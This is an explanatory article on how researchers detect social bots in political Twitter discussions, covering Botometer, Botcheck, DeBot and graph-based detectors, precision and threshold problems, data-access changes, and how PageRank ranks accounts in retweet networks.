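# Social bots in political Twitter networks: how they are identified and how central they are compared with human accounts

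## Bots in political discussion on Twitter

A social bot is a social network account run wholly or partly by software that posts, retweets or replies among human users. Researchers have looked for bots in Twitter discussions of elections, referendums and protests since about 2010. At first they mostly asked how many bots there were and how much they posted. Later they also mapped each discussion as a network and compared the positions of bots and human accounts, to see whether bots were among the accounts that many others repeat or at the margins, where few people pass anything on. In these studies, a human account is any account without a bot label, whether or not anyone checked that a person runs it.

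### Posts, retweets and followers

Twitter launched in 2006 and was renamed X in July 2023. Its users write short posts, or tweets, which anyone can read unless the writer has made the account private. People who follow an account receive its posts in their feed. Accounts don't have to follow their followers back, so a politician may have millions of followers and follow a few hundred people. A reply is a public answer to a post. A mention is an account's name with an @ sign before it, which alerts that account to the post. A hashtag is a word with a # before it that marks a post's topic. Some accounts also had a verification badge, which showed that Twitter had confirmed them as authentic and of public interest, though the badge lost that meaning once the company began to sell it.

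A retweet republishes someone else's post, under the original author's name, to the retweeter's own followers. Most of the network studies are based on retweets because each one passes on a particular message, at a known time, to people who might otherwise have missed it. Replies, mentions and follows are weaker evidence of this, since a reply may be part of a quarrel, a mention may go unnoticed, and a follow may be ten years old. Researchers often also treat a retweet as a mild sign of agreement. This is less reliable because people also spread opponents' posts to expose them, and a program may spread any post that contains a keyword.

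In a retweet network, each account is a node, and an edge runs from the account that retweets to the account it retweets. An account that many others retweet has many incoming edges. Centrality scores measure an account's position in the network. PageRank, for example, is high for accounts whose retweeters are themselves often retweeted.

### What counts as a social bot

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of social bots. *Exploring social bots* (2024), a paper on detecting them, lists definitions that range from any account controlled by software to programs designed to mimic people and perhaps to change how they behave. Computer scientists tend to stress the technical side, and social scientists the social consequences. In *Bots, elections, and social media*, Ferrara defines a bot broadly as an account "predominantly controlled by software rather than a human user", whatever its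 owner intends.

Journalists and some researchers also use "bot" for accounts that no software runs. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) proposes keeping "social bot" for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for those that people control by hand. A sockpuppet is a false identity, usually operated by a person. If that person has a political purpose, and especially if a government pays them, they are usually called a troll. The best-known trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that reportedly employed hundreds of people to post pro-Russian material under invented names. After the 2016 US election, British and American journalists used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably.

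Many accounts fall between bots and purely human accounts. A cyborg is an account that a person and a program share, but there is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg. An account that uses a scheduling tool to send tweets overnight might qualify. This uncertainty matters in practice because, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, even a little human activity can make a feature-based detector misclassify an account.

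A coordinated group is several accounts that push the same message by arrangement. Its members may be bots or "clickworkers", people who like and share posts for small payments. In the 2017 UK general election, some supporters let campaigns automate their real profiles, which gave the campaigns automated accounts with real people's names and histories. Because automation is a property of a single account and coordination is a relationship between several, a study can find either without the other.

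These definitions lead to different classifications of a newspaper's account where software posts every headline as the article goes online and an editor checks in occasionally. Gorwa and Guilbeault raise this case, using the BBC as their example, and leave open whether such an account is a bot or a cyborg. It is a bot by Ferrara's definition and by the broad definition at the start of this section, since software runs it and it posts among human users. It is not a bot if a bot must also pass itself off as a person, because it carries the newspaper's name.

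The narrower definition of a bot fits the concern behind the political studies, which is about accounts that people mistake for fellow citizens. But a detector can't observe intent directly. It relies on behavior, such as posting at all hours and seldom talking to anyone, so it may label a newspaper's account a bot. Because people retweet newspapers heavily, a handful of newspapers labeled as bots could make bots as a group look central in the network.

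### From faked grassroots support to the 2016 election

The first political cases involved astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In 2010 a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign on Twitter against a candidate in the special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts. During that year's midterm elections, bots supported some candidates and attacked others, partly by posting thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites. In Russia a year later, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault, bots instead flooded the hashtags that activists were using to discuss the presidential election, so that the activists could hardly find one another's posts. Researchers later suspected similar interference in Syria and Mexico. In most such cases they could not establish who was behind the accounts.

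*Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016), published just before the election that November, brought the subject to wide notice. Bessi and Ferrara chose 23 hashtags and keywords about the candidates and debates, and queried Twitter's search service for them every ten seconds during three periods between 16 September and 21 October. They collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts.

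They then ran BotOrNot, a program (later renamed Botometer) that rates how bot-like an account is, on the 50,000 most active accounts. Twitter's limits on queries made it impractical to test the rest. The 50,000 were only about 2% of the accounts but had written some 12.6 million tweets, about 60% of the total. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were as follows:

| Label | Accounts | Tweets |
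|---|---|---|
| Bot | 7,183 | 2.3 million |
| Human | 40,163 | 10.3 million |
| Undecided, suspended or deleted | 2,654 | not given |

From these, Bessi and Ferrara estimated that the whole discussion contained at least 400,000 bots (roughly 15% of accounts), which wrote 3.8 million tweets (roughly 19% of the total). Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, still cites the finding that bots generated 20% of election content.

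These estimates deserve some caution, both because most accounts were never tested and because the detector makes mistakes. They match the shares among the tested accounts (7,183 is 14% of 50,000, and 2.3 million is 18% of 12.6 million), so the calculation in effect assumes that bots are as common among the 98% of accounts nobody tested as among the busiest 2%. Bots tend to post a lot, so they are quite possibly rarer among people who tweeted once after a debate. Unlike the count of 7,183, the estimate of 400,000 depends on this assumption as well as on the detector.

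Earlier versions of BotOrNot tended to label organisations as bots, because several employees often share an account and together post more than one person would. Bessi and Ferrara used a corrected version. They manually checked the few hundred accounts with the highest bot scores and recognised no news agencies or political parties among them.

Bessi and Ferrara found that human accounts replied to other human accounts about ten times as much as they replied to bots. However, they found no significant difference between the amounts of human and bot content that human accounts retweeted. They took this to mean that bots were effective at spreading information among people.

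Bessi and Ferrara also looked for bots in the dense centre of the retweet network, using k-cores. A k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing every account with fewer than k connections. As k rose from 10 to 100, the share of bots grew from about 3% to more than 12%, and Bessi and Ferrara concluded that bots become increasingly central. But the share of accounts labelled human also grew, while the share of unknown accounts fell steeply. Bessi and Ferrara explained that accounts in the dense cores are more active and so give the detector more data. If so, at least part of the fourfold rise comes from better labelling towards the centre, and the rise alone cannot show that bots became more common there relative to human accounts. A fairer test would measure the fraction of labelled accounts that are bots at each value of k.

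### How researchers obtained the data, and how they lost it

Nearly all of this research concerns Twitter because Twitter offered a free application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's program could request data directly. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that Facebook's public interface did not allow the study of bots. *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021) lists the usual requests: posts that contain a word or hashtag, an account's followers, its past posts, and the accounts that retweeted a given tweet. Limits on the number of requests reset about every fifteen minutes, so a program left running could collect a great deal of data.

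Most election studies, including Bessi and Ferrara's, collected tweets by keyword. The method is cheap, but the resulting network leaves out anyone who discusses a candidate without using a listed term. Coverage was also uncertain. According to *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016), many researchers settled for a free stream that was supposed to contain 1% of all tweets. Bessi and Ferrara chose the search service to get every matching tweet, but *High-level Approaches* describes the free search as also returning only a 1% sample of the past seven days.

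The later Academic API removed much of this difficulty by opening the full archive of past tweets, and *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found the API's keyword samples almost complete. But a search of the archive returned only what was still on the platform that day. This was a particular problem for studying bots, because any that Twitter had suspended since the election were missing, along with their tweets.

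On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API a week later. Its new owner, Elon Musk, blamed abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Twitter postponed the change several times but kept the policy. Academics had been able to fetch about 10 million tweets a month for free. According to Nieman Lab, the new $100 monthly plan allowed 10,000, and serious work required an Enterprise contract at $42,000 a month or more. By November 2023 researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform (The Japan Times, 2023). In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The yearly number grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then dropped by 13%. They expect a further fall because much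 of the 2024 work probably used older data.

Access is somewhat easier to buy in 2026. X has replaced its flat-rate plans of $200 and $5,000 with pay-per-use pricing (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Under the new plan, a customer can fetch at most 3 million posts a month, and X directs anyone who needs more to an Enterprise contract. Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a competing service, lists the price as half a cent per post. At that price, a collection the size of Bessi and Ferrara's would cost over $100,000, and it would take seven months under the cap. Searches also cover only the past seven days unless X grants an upgrade.

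European law may give researchers a cheaper way to get data from X. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, including €40 million for failures on data access. X then promised to give eligible researchers free access and to remove the clause in its terms that barred them from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

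Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, consider this a real improvement but identify two gaps. X has promised "appropriate volumes" of data without specifying how much that is, and technical barriers may still block scrapers that the contract no longer forbids. The fine is also being challenged, and the United States has said it will join the effort to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

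Most network studies of political bots use data from before 2023, mainly from 2016 to 2021, so they describe Twitter as it was then.

Some researchers conclude from these data that bots are at the edge of the network, where they retweet often but human accounts seldom retweet them. Others find that bots are more central than one would expect from their numbers. Critics of both conclusions reply that the bot labels contain too many errors to allow a comparison.

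## How automated accounts are told apart from human ones

Researchers outside Twitter can rarely establish who or what runs an account, so they infer it from public data such as the profile, the wording and timing of posts, and the account's connections. A bot detector is a program that uses some of this data to assign an account a label or a bot score, usually between 0 and 1. Most detectors compare one account at a time with accounts that people have already labelled. Others look for accounts that act in similar ways at the same time, or use the links between accounts.

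### Precision and recall

A detector can label a human account as a bot, which is a false positive, or miss a bot. Precision is the share of accounts labelled as bots that are bots. Recall is the share of all bots that the detector finds.

Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, give counts that show the difference. Annotators labelled a sample of accounts that followed the two finalists in Chile's 2021 presidential election, and the researchers compared these labels with the output of their own detector, Botcheck:

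| | Annotators: bot | Annotators: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botcheck: bot | 67 | 20 | 87 |
| Botcheck: human | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 71 | 804 | 875 |

Botcheck labelled 87 of the 875 accounts as bots, and the annotators agreed on 67, so its precision was 67/87, or 0.77. The annotators found 71 bots in all, so its recall was 67/71, or 0.94. Botcheck labelled 97% of the accounts correctly, but accuracy means little when bots are rare. Labelling every account human would have been 92% accurate and found no bots.

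Classification errors can distort a comparison of bots' and humans' network positions. If a detection method has low precision, the bot group includes people, and one popular person may raise the group's average centrality. If it has low recall, the missed bots are counted as humans.

### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer, which Bessi and Ferrara used under its earlier name, became the most common detector in this research. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) explain in *Botometer 101* how version 4 works. The program takes an account's profile, its 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mention it. From these it computes more than 1,000 features, each a number describing one aspect of the account. Some come from the profile, such as the length of the user name or whether the account still has the default picture. Others describe the accounts it follows, the retweets and mentions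 involving it, and the timing, wording and emotional tone of its posts.

A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then turns the features into a score. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in "bot" or "human". One tree might test whether the account posts more than a hundred times a day and, if so, whether it ever replies to anyone. In a simple random forest, the score is the share of trees that end in "bot", so an account scores 0.7 if 70 of 100 trees do.

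A training algorithm picks the questions that best separate bots from humans among accounts with known labels, so a high score means that an account resembles the bots in the training data. Botometer's training accounts came from many sources. Annotators judged some accounts by eye, and researchers bought fake followers from companies, collected self-declared bots, and used thousands of celebrities as examples of humans. The mix is unbalanced for political research because nearly half of the approximately 37,600 bots belonged to one group that shared scam sites, while the two sets made up of political bots held only 567 accounts.

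Yang and colleagues tested the classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled accounts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The classifier achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, the test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts, and a scam-site bot is easy to recognise after training on thousands like it.

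Unfamiliar accounts are much harder to classify. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) tested version 3 of Botometer on six further collections of accounts, where it averaged 42% recall and 52% precision. They attributed these poor results to the variety of bots. Human accounts looked much alike across collections, but the signs of a bot depended on its purpose. Fake followers were distinguished by which accounts they followed and how aggressively, and traditional spam accounts by their heavy use of adjectives.

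Version 4 therefore has a separate forest for each type of bot. The experiments used six types: simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and other bots. Each specialised forest is trained on equal numbers of bots and humans, so the scam-site accounts no longer outweigh the political ones. A seventh forest, trained on all the data, recognises humans.

The program classifies an account by comparing the highest bot score from the six specialised forests with 1 minus the bot score from the general forest. For example, if the highest specialised score is 0.8, from the political forest, and the general forest returns 0.3, the account counts as a bot because 0.8 is greater than 0.7. Finally, the program rescales the winning forest's score.

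This raised average recall on the six collections to 84% and precision to 64%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because two of the six collections shared bots with the new training data. On average, more than a third of the flagged accounts were still human. Errors may be far more common in published studies. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that such studies had counted as bots and found no bots.

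Botometer's wording and sentiment features are designed for English, so it offers a second score without them for other languages. The two scores are not comparable. Scores also change because they depend on an account's latest 200 tweets. Yang and colleagues tracked one account that posted about 16 tweets a week, and its score fluctuated over 15 months. They advise researchers to score accounts right after collecting the tweets, before the scores change and Twitter suspends some of the accounts.

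### Cheaper classifiers for large discussions

Twitter's limits allowed Botometer to check at most 43,200 accounts a day per access key. For *Insights into elections*, Schuchard and Crooks (2021) bought three Botometer licences to check 3.2 million accounts from the 2018 US midterm campaign. At the full rate, this would take about 25 days.

Ferrara had faced the same obstacle with over 2 million accounts from the 2017 French election. In *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017), he built a simpler classifier that used only tweets and profile data he had already collected, so it could also label accounts that Twitter had since suspended or deleted.

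BotometerLite follows the same idea. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) reduced the input to 20 features from an account's profile. These include its number of followers, how fast it gains them, the ratio of followers to friends and the number of digits in its name. One feature measures how random the user name looks by comparing its pairs of neighbouring characters with those in 2 million real names. Twitter allowed about 8.6 million profile requests a day, about 200 times Botometer's limit. Each collected tweet also included its author's profile at that moment, so the method works on old data without further requests.

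The same paper found that the training collections were inconsistent with one another. When the researchers trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, which suggests that the two sets of annotators applied contradictory standards. In one hand-labelled collection, annotators agreed only 75% of the time. The researchers then tried every combination of eight candidate collections and chose a version trained on five, which generalised better than one trained on all eight.

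Bot-hunter, from Carnegie Mellon University, offers several models for different amounts of data. *Its All in a Name* (Beskow and Carley, 2018) describes four tiers. The last column of the table below scales their processing times to a discussion with a million accounts.

| Tier | Data used | Time for 250 accounts | Time for a million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User name or text of one tweet | not given | not given |
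| 1 | Profile and one tweet | 1.9 seconds | about 2 hours |
| 2 | Profile and past tweets | 3.7 minutes | about 10 days |
| 3 | The above and friends' past tweets | 20 hours | about 9 years |

The higher tiers are more accurate, but researchers can apply them only to a sample. Tier 0 is simple but surprisingly useful. Beskow and Carley noticed that many bots in two harassment campaigns had random 15-character names, so they trained a classifier to recognise such names and ran it on 433 million tweets. It picked out 1.7 million accounts. Of the 100 they inspected by hand, five had been suspended, eight had disappeared and the other 87 all appeared automated.

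They proposed these accounts as training data for other detectors. The typical one had six followers, compared with 277 for an ordinary active account. A classifier trained on such examples will tend to associate a small following with automation, and BotometerLite uses follower count directly. Accounts with few followers also tend to get few retweets. Part of any gap in centrality between bots and humans may therefore come from the detector, which is less likely to label a popular account as a bot.

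### Choosing a threshold

Network studies usually need to separate bots from humans, so researchers must turn scores into labels. Bessi and Ferrara used a threshold of 0.5, as many others have. Some researchers use 0.7, and cautious ones use 0.8. Schuchard and Crooks used 0.8 for both Botometer and Bot-hunter to keep only the most certain cases.

Botometer gives each account a score and a "complete automation probability", which combines the score with an estimate of how common bots are on Twitter. Only the second is a probability, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. In an example in *Botometer 101*, the probability is 90% at a score of 0.96, meaning that 90% of accounts with that score or higher are bots (a precision of 90%). Yang and colleagues call the remaining 10% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of humans whom a detector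 flags, which can be much smaller. In the Chilean check, 20 of the 87 flagged accounts (23%) were human, but those 20 were only 2.5% of all the humans.

A higher threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall, and it may also change which kinds of bots remain in the study. Schuchard and Crooks note that simple bots tend to score above 0.8 on Botometer and more human-like ones between 0.5 and 0.7. If so, a study with a threshold of 0.8 leaves out the bots that people are perhaps most likely to mistake for fellow citizens and retweet.

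In an example from Yang and colleagues, changing the threshold reversed a comparison between tweets about two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, and tweets about Apple shares. Likely bots wrote a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7. This happened because scores in the cryptocurrency discussions clustered around 0.6, whereas the Apple discussion had more scores near 1. Where possible, Yang and colleagues recommend labelling some accounts from the discussion by hand and choosing the threshold that works best on them. Otherwise, they recommend repeating the analysis at several thresholds, or comparing the whole distributions of scores, which requires no threshold.

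Another approach fixes the percentage of accounts to label as bots. Mendoza and colleagues describe a detector for Chile's 2020 referendum that ranked accounts by how far they departed from normal human behaviour. Its developers set the cut-off at 7.5% to match an earlier estimate of the share of bots on Twitter. This avoids arguments about what a score means, but it assumes the share of bots in advance. Researchers can therefore use the method to compare the most bot-like accounts with the rest, but not to establish how many bots took part.

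### A detector built for Chile

Mendoza and colleagues built Botcheck because studies of elections in Spanish-speaking countries often relied on detectors trained mainly on English. Their training data came from Feng's *TwiBot-20* (2021), a public collection of accounts in many languages, labelled by paid volunteers from the internet. It contained 2,929 bots and 3,582 humans who tweeted mostly in Spanish. At least four of five annotators had agreed on each label, using signs such as repeated tweets, unoriginal content and links to advertising.

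Botcheck computes 265 features from an account's profile and recent tweets, including counts of verbs and names that Spanish-language software extracts, and passes them to a random forest. In five-fold cross-validation, its precision for bots was 0.95 and its recall 0.86. On the same accounts, Botometer version 4 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.49 with a cautious threshold, and a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.61 without one. The comparison favours Botcheck because it was trained on other accounts from the same collection, but Botometer still missed many bots that the annotators recognised.

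The researchers then ran an outside test on accounts from the Chilean election. They identified 1.06 million followers of Gabriel Boric and José Antonio Kast, drew a 10% sample, and had five annotators label each of 1,060 accounts from it. They kept the 875 accounts on which at least four annotators agreed, and the first table shows the resulting counts. Many published detectors are never tested on new accounts from the election under study.

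Botcheck's precision was 0.77 on the Chilean sample, down from 0.95 in cross-validation. The rarity of bots in the sample is enough to explain the drop, though Mendoza and colleagues take it as a sign that Botcheck loses precision over time. Bots made up 45% of the accounts in the training data but 8% of those in the Chilean sample. In cross-validation, Botcheck found 86% of bots and wrongly flagged 4% of humans. At those rates it would have found 61 of the 71 Chilean bots and wrongly flagged 32 of the 804 humans, for a precision of 0.66, which is lower than the 0.77 it achieved. When humans greatly outnumber bots, any detector with even a small error rate among humans produces many false positives.

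The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out accounts on which annotators disagreed. It also measured how well Botcheck matches human judgement, and annotators may be wrong about which accounts are automated. Botcheck labelled 5,038 accounts in the whole 10% sample as bots. If its precision was 0.77 there too, nearly 1,200 of those accounts were run by people.

The Spanish-language bots in Botcheck's training data retweeted less than humans did, whereas studies of English-language bots have found the opposite. The share of retweets in an account's timeline was among Botcheck's most important features, so it may be weak at recognising bots among accounts that mainly retweet. This is a concern for research on retweet networks, where such accounts would appear most often.

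### Accounts that act in step

DeBot, from the University of New Mexico, needs no labelled accounts. It rests on the idea that two people may tweet in the same second by chance but won't keep doing so for hours. Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017), in *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, describe four steps:

1. The program collects tweets on trending topics.
2. It uses hashing, a fast way to group similar records, to find accounts with similar timing.
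3. It records everything that these accounts post over the next few hours.
4. It calculates how closely their activity matches and reports the closest matches as groups of bots.

The last step compares series of posts using time warping, which stretches or shifts one series slightly to fit another, so two bots still match if one lags a few seconds behind. Schuchard and Crooks give the criterion as more than 40 synchronised events within a time window.

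Chavoshi and colleagues argue that false positives are almost impossible under such a rule. Within 12 weeks, Twitter had suspended about 45% of the accounts DeBot identified as bots, and BotOrNot gave 59% of them a score of at least 0.5. Paid judges examined fifty pairs of matched accounts and found that 94% of the synchronised tweets also shared the same information. These results are good evidence that the accounts were connected, but none of the checks directly measures how many were automated.

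DeBot has low recall because it can only find bots among the accounts it is monitoring, and it misses bots whose posting times don't match another account's. By February 2017 its archive held 710,000 bots. Schuchard and Crooks looked up their election accounts in this archive, so any bot that DeBot had never recorded counted as human unless another detector flagged it. They also ran Botometer and Bot-hunter, and only eight accounts were labeled as bots by all three detectors.

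Other methods look for coordination in what accounts do or write. One method, called "digital DNA", turns an account's history into a string of letters, with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Accounts whose strings share an unusually long stretch probably follow the same program. Another method finds clusters of nearly identical texts. These methods can expose what Yang, Varol and colleagues call social spambots, which look normal individually but promote the same hashtags together. BotometerLite can't find coordination because it evaluates each account separately.

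Methods that compare accounts with one another need a shortcut, such as DeBot's hashing, to reduce the number of comparisons, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. These methods can also flag people who coordinate by hand.

### Detectors that use the network

Some early methods assumed that people seldom connect with fake accounts. Researchers started with a few accounts known to be genuine or fake, divided the network into communities, and labelled each account to match the known account in its community. *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments that undermined this assumption. In one, a network of bots connected with up to 80% of the users it approached. Some people also follow back anyone who follows them.

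Cornelissen and colleagues tried to tell bots from humans using only the network around each account. They recorded whom each account followed and whom those accounts followed in turn, computed network measures from these links, and clustered the accounts without using labels. The clusters matched existing bot and human labels for 70% of accounts. This is a weak result, since about two thirds of the accounts were human and labelling every account human would have scored nearly as well.

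Newer detectors use graph neural networks. These represent each account as a list of numbers based on its profile and tweets. The model then updates each account's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, the accounts it is linked to, using weights learned in training. After one round, an account's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after two they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. A final step converts the numbers into a probability that the account is a bot. Some versions learn separate weights for different types of link, so that a retweet can count differently from a follow. These detectors are meant to be harder to evade, on the assumption that an operator can easily change a bot's profile or wording but has less control over the accounts around it.

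These methods need large labelled networks. An earlier dataset, TwiBot-20, had only 11,826 labelled accounts, and Feng found that existing detectors performed worse on it than their developers had reported elsewhere. For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million accounts, 14% of them labelled as bots. They started from the Twitter account of a machine-learning conference and followed links outward, deliberately choosing varied accounts. The data cover 14 kinds of connection, including follows, retweets, replies and mentions.

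Software produced most of the labels. Five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and the researchers trained seven classifiers on 800 of them. They discarded the least certain 40% of each classifier's labels, combined the rest with eight hand-written rules (for example, on spam words) and trained a final classifier to label all million accounts. It agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing. If 14% of those 200 were also bots, labeling every account human would have matched the experts on about 86%.

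Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors, and the five that performed best on TwiBot-22 were all graph-based. This probably reflects a real advantage, but three of the seven classifiers used to label the dataset were graph neural networks. A graph-based detector may score well partly because it reproduces their output.

Graph-based detectors can also bias research on centrality, because some use an account's centrality as a feature and others can learn something similar from its links. If such a detector treats a marginal position as a sign of automation, a later finding that bots are marginal partly results from how they were identified. Botometer's features on retweets and mentions cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Researchers can avoid it by labelling accounts only from the timing or wording of their posts before computing centrality.

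### Language models as detectors and as bots

A language model learns patterns of wording from a large body of text, and researchers can adapt one to classify an account from its tweets. Mendoza and colleagues tried several on their Spanish-language accounts. RoBERTa, applied to English translations of the tweets, and XLM-T, a multilingual model for tweets, each reached 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for Botcheck's random forest. The language models used only the tweets, whereas Botcheck also used profiles and patterns of activity. They were also older text classifiers, much smaller than the systems behind current chatbots.

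*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) considers newer language models both as detectors and as a threat to detection. Earlier bots often repeated themselves, and Feng and colleagues note that some hid their messages among tweets copied from real users. An operator can now use a language model to write new text for every post and answer replies, which removes the repetition and limited vocabulary that many detectors rely on. Botcheck is probably vulnerable to this, since its accuracy fell from 91% to 82% without its features on the content of tweets, a larger drop than when the researchers removed either of its other two sources of data. Synchronised timing and unusual connections may remain useful signs, because better writing does not change them.

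Evidence on bots that use AI is still thin. The Observatory on Social Media's *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023) contains tweets from 1,140 such bots on Twitter and 1,140 human accounts. Half of these accounts are bots, so a detector tested on them would be less precise in an ordinary discussion, where bots are a smaller share of accounts, as in Chile. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) detects bots run by language models using both the meaning of an account's posts and the account's behaviour.

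*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) looks for signs of automation in an account's history. The public Twitter datasets it uses include one from 2017 and one from 2020, whose accounts predate chatbots such as ChatGPT. A detector that does well on those two may still fail on X, where both the bots and the platform have changed. To find out what works now, researchers would need newly labelled accounts from X, which are expensive to collect under its current access rules.

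### Which tools still run in 2026

Botometer is now mainly an archive. According to *Botometer X Python API* (2024), documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, it has returned stored scores since June 2024, calculated with the BotometerLite model from data collected before June 2023. The archive therefore has no scores for accounts created after that data was collected, and an account that has changed hands keeps its old score. According to *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated Indiana University catalogue entry, users can also calculate new scores from data they supply. This would still allow work on current accounts, for anyone who can obtain the data.

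DeBot seems to have stopped running long ago, as the newest count on its project page, the University of New Mexico's *What is DeBot?*, dates from March 2017. Bot-hunter had no public interface when Schuchard and Crooks used it, and its developers gave them access on request. Feng and colleagues published code for the detectors they tested on TwiBot-22, so researchers can retrain them on new accounts.

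Training a new detector was already the best option when Botometer still worked in full. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide to detection, recommends that researchers who need high accuracy label bots and humans from the discussion they are studying and train a classifier on them. The guide acknowledges that many projects lack the resources to do this. Most of the published network studies used a ready-made detector.

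## How PageRank measures an account's place in a retweet network

Comparing bots with human accounts requires a network that contains both and a score for each account's position in it. Most comparisons use retweets, and many use PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The same account can rank near the top or at the bottom, depending on how the researchers built the network and which score they chose.

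### From tweets to a weighted network

A retweet record lists the account that retweeted, the author of the original post, and the time. To build the network, a program creates a node for every account and reads the retweets one by one. The first time account A retweets account B, it draws an edge from A to B with a weight of 1. Each further retweet of B by A adds 1 to the weight, so an edge of weight 7 means A has retweeted seven of B's posts. The edges have a direction because B may never have retweeted A.

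Martin-Gutierrez, Losada and Benito (2018), in *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns*, built retweet networks from about 1.8 million tweets on each of Spain's 2015 and 2016 general elections. They made one network for each day and one for each full 18-day period. Each day started at 4 a.m. UTC to avoid splitting a normal waking day. The 18-day networks have more edges but don't preserve the order of events, so a path can combine a retweet from the last day with one from the first.

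Many accounts are dangling nodes, meaning they have incoming edges but no outgoing ones, and PageRank has to treat them specially. For example, a party leader may be retweeted by thousands of people and retweet nobody. Collecting tweets by search term creates more dangling nodes, because a newspaper that often retweets its own reporters will appear to retweet no one if none of those posts contains a search term.

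### The missing path between retweeters

Suppose Ana writes a post and Ben retweets it. Carla, who follows Ben but not Ana, sees his retweet and retweets the post too. Twitter's data named only the original author of a retweeted post, so the network has an edge from Ben to Ana and another from Carla to Ana. It has no edge between Carla and Ben, even though the post reached Carla through him. As Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues note, this produces a network full of large stars, each with an author in the middle and retweeters around the outside.

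This is a serious limitation for research on bots. If Ben is a bot built to put other people's posts in front of new readers, he has succeeded with Carla but receives no incoming edge for it. The error can also favour bots. When a celebrity retweets a bot's post and ten thousand fans retweet it in turn, the bot receives all ten thousand edges and the celebrity none. A retweet network records whose posts people repeat, but it is a poor guide to who brought those posts to their attention. The retweet records don't contain that step, though researchers can guess at it from follower lists and timestamps.

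For the same reason, a path through the network does not trace a single message. An edge from Carla to Ben would mean that she had retweeted something Ben wrote himself. If Ben had also retweeted Ana, the path from Carla to Ana would join retweets of two different posts.

### The PageRank formula

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, treated a link to a web page as a kind of citation. A simple count of links would make them all equal. PageRank instead gives more weight to a link from a page that itself has a high score, and less to a link from a page with many other links. With accounts in place of pages and retweets in place of links, the formula is:

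$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{PR(j)}{k_j}$$

Here *PR(i)* is the score of account *i*, *N* is the number of accounts, and the sum runs over every account *j* that retweeted *i*. *k<sub>j</sub>* is the number of accounts that *j* retweeted, so each account divides its score equally among those it retweets. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. Every account also gets (1 − *d*)/*N*, whether or not anyone retweets it.

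Brin and Page explain the score with a "random surfer", here a reader who starts at a random account. At each step, the reader has an 85% chance of moving to one of the accounts that the current account has retweeted and a 15% chance of jumping to an account chosen at random from the whole network. An account's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. In a network without dangling nodes, the reader follows between five and six edges, on average, before each jump.

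Papers define *d* differently. Brin and Page describe it as the chance of getting bored, but in their formula that chance is 1 − *d*. *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (Gayo-Avello, 2010), a study of spam accounts, uses *d* for the chance of a jump and sets it at 0.15, which is equivalent to *d* = 0.85 in Brin and Page's formula.

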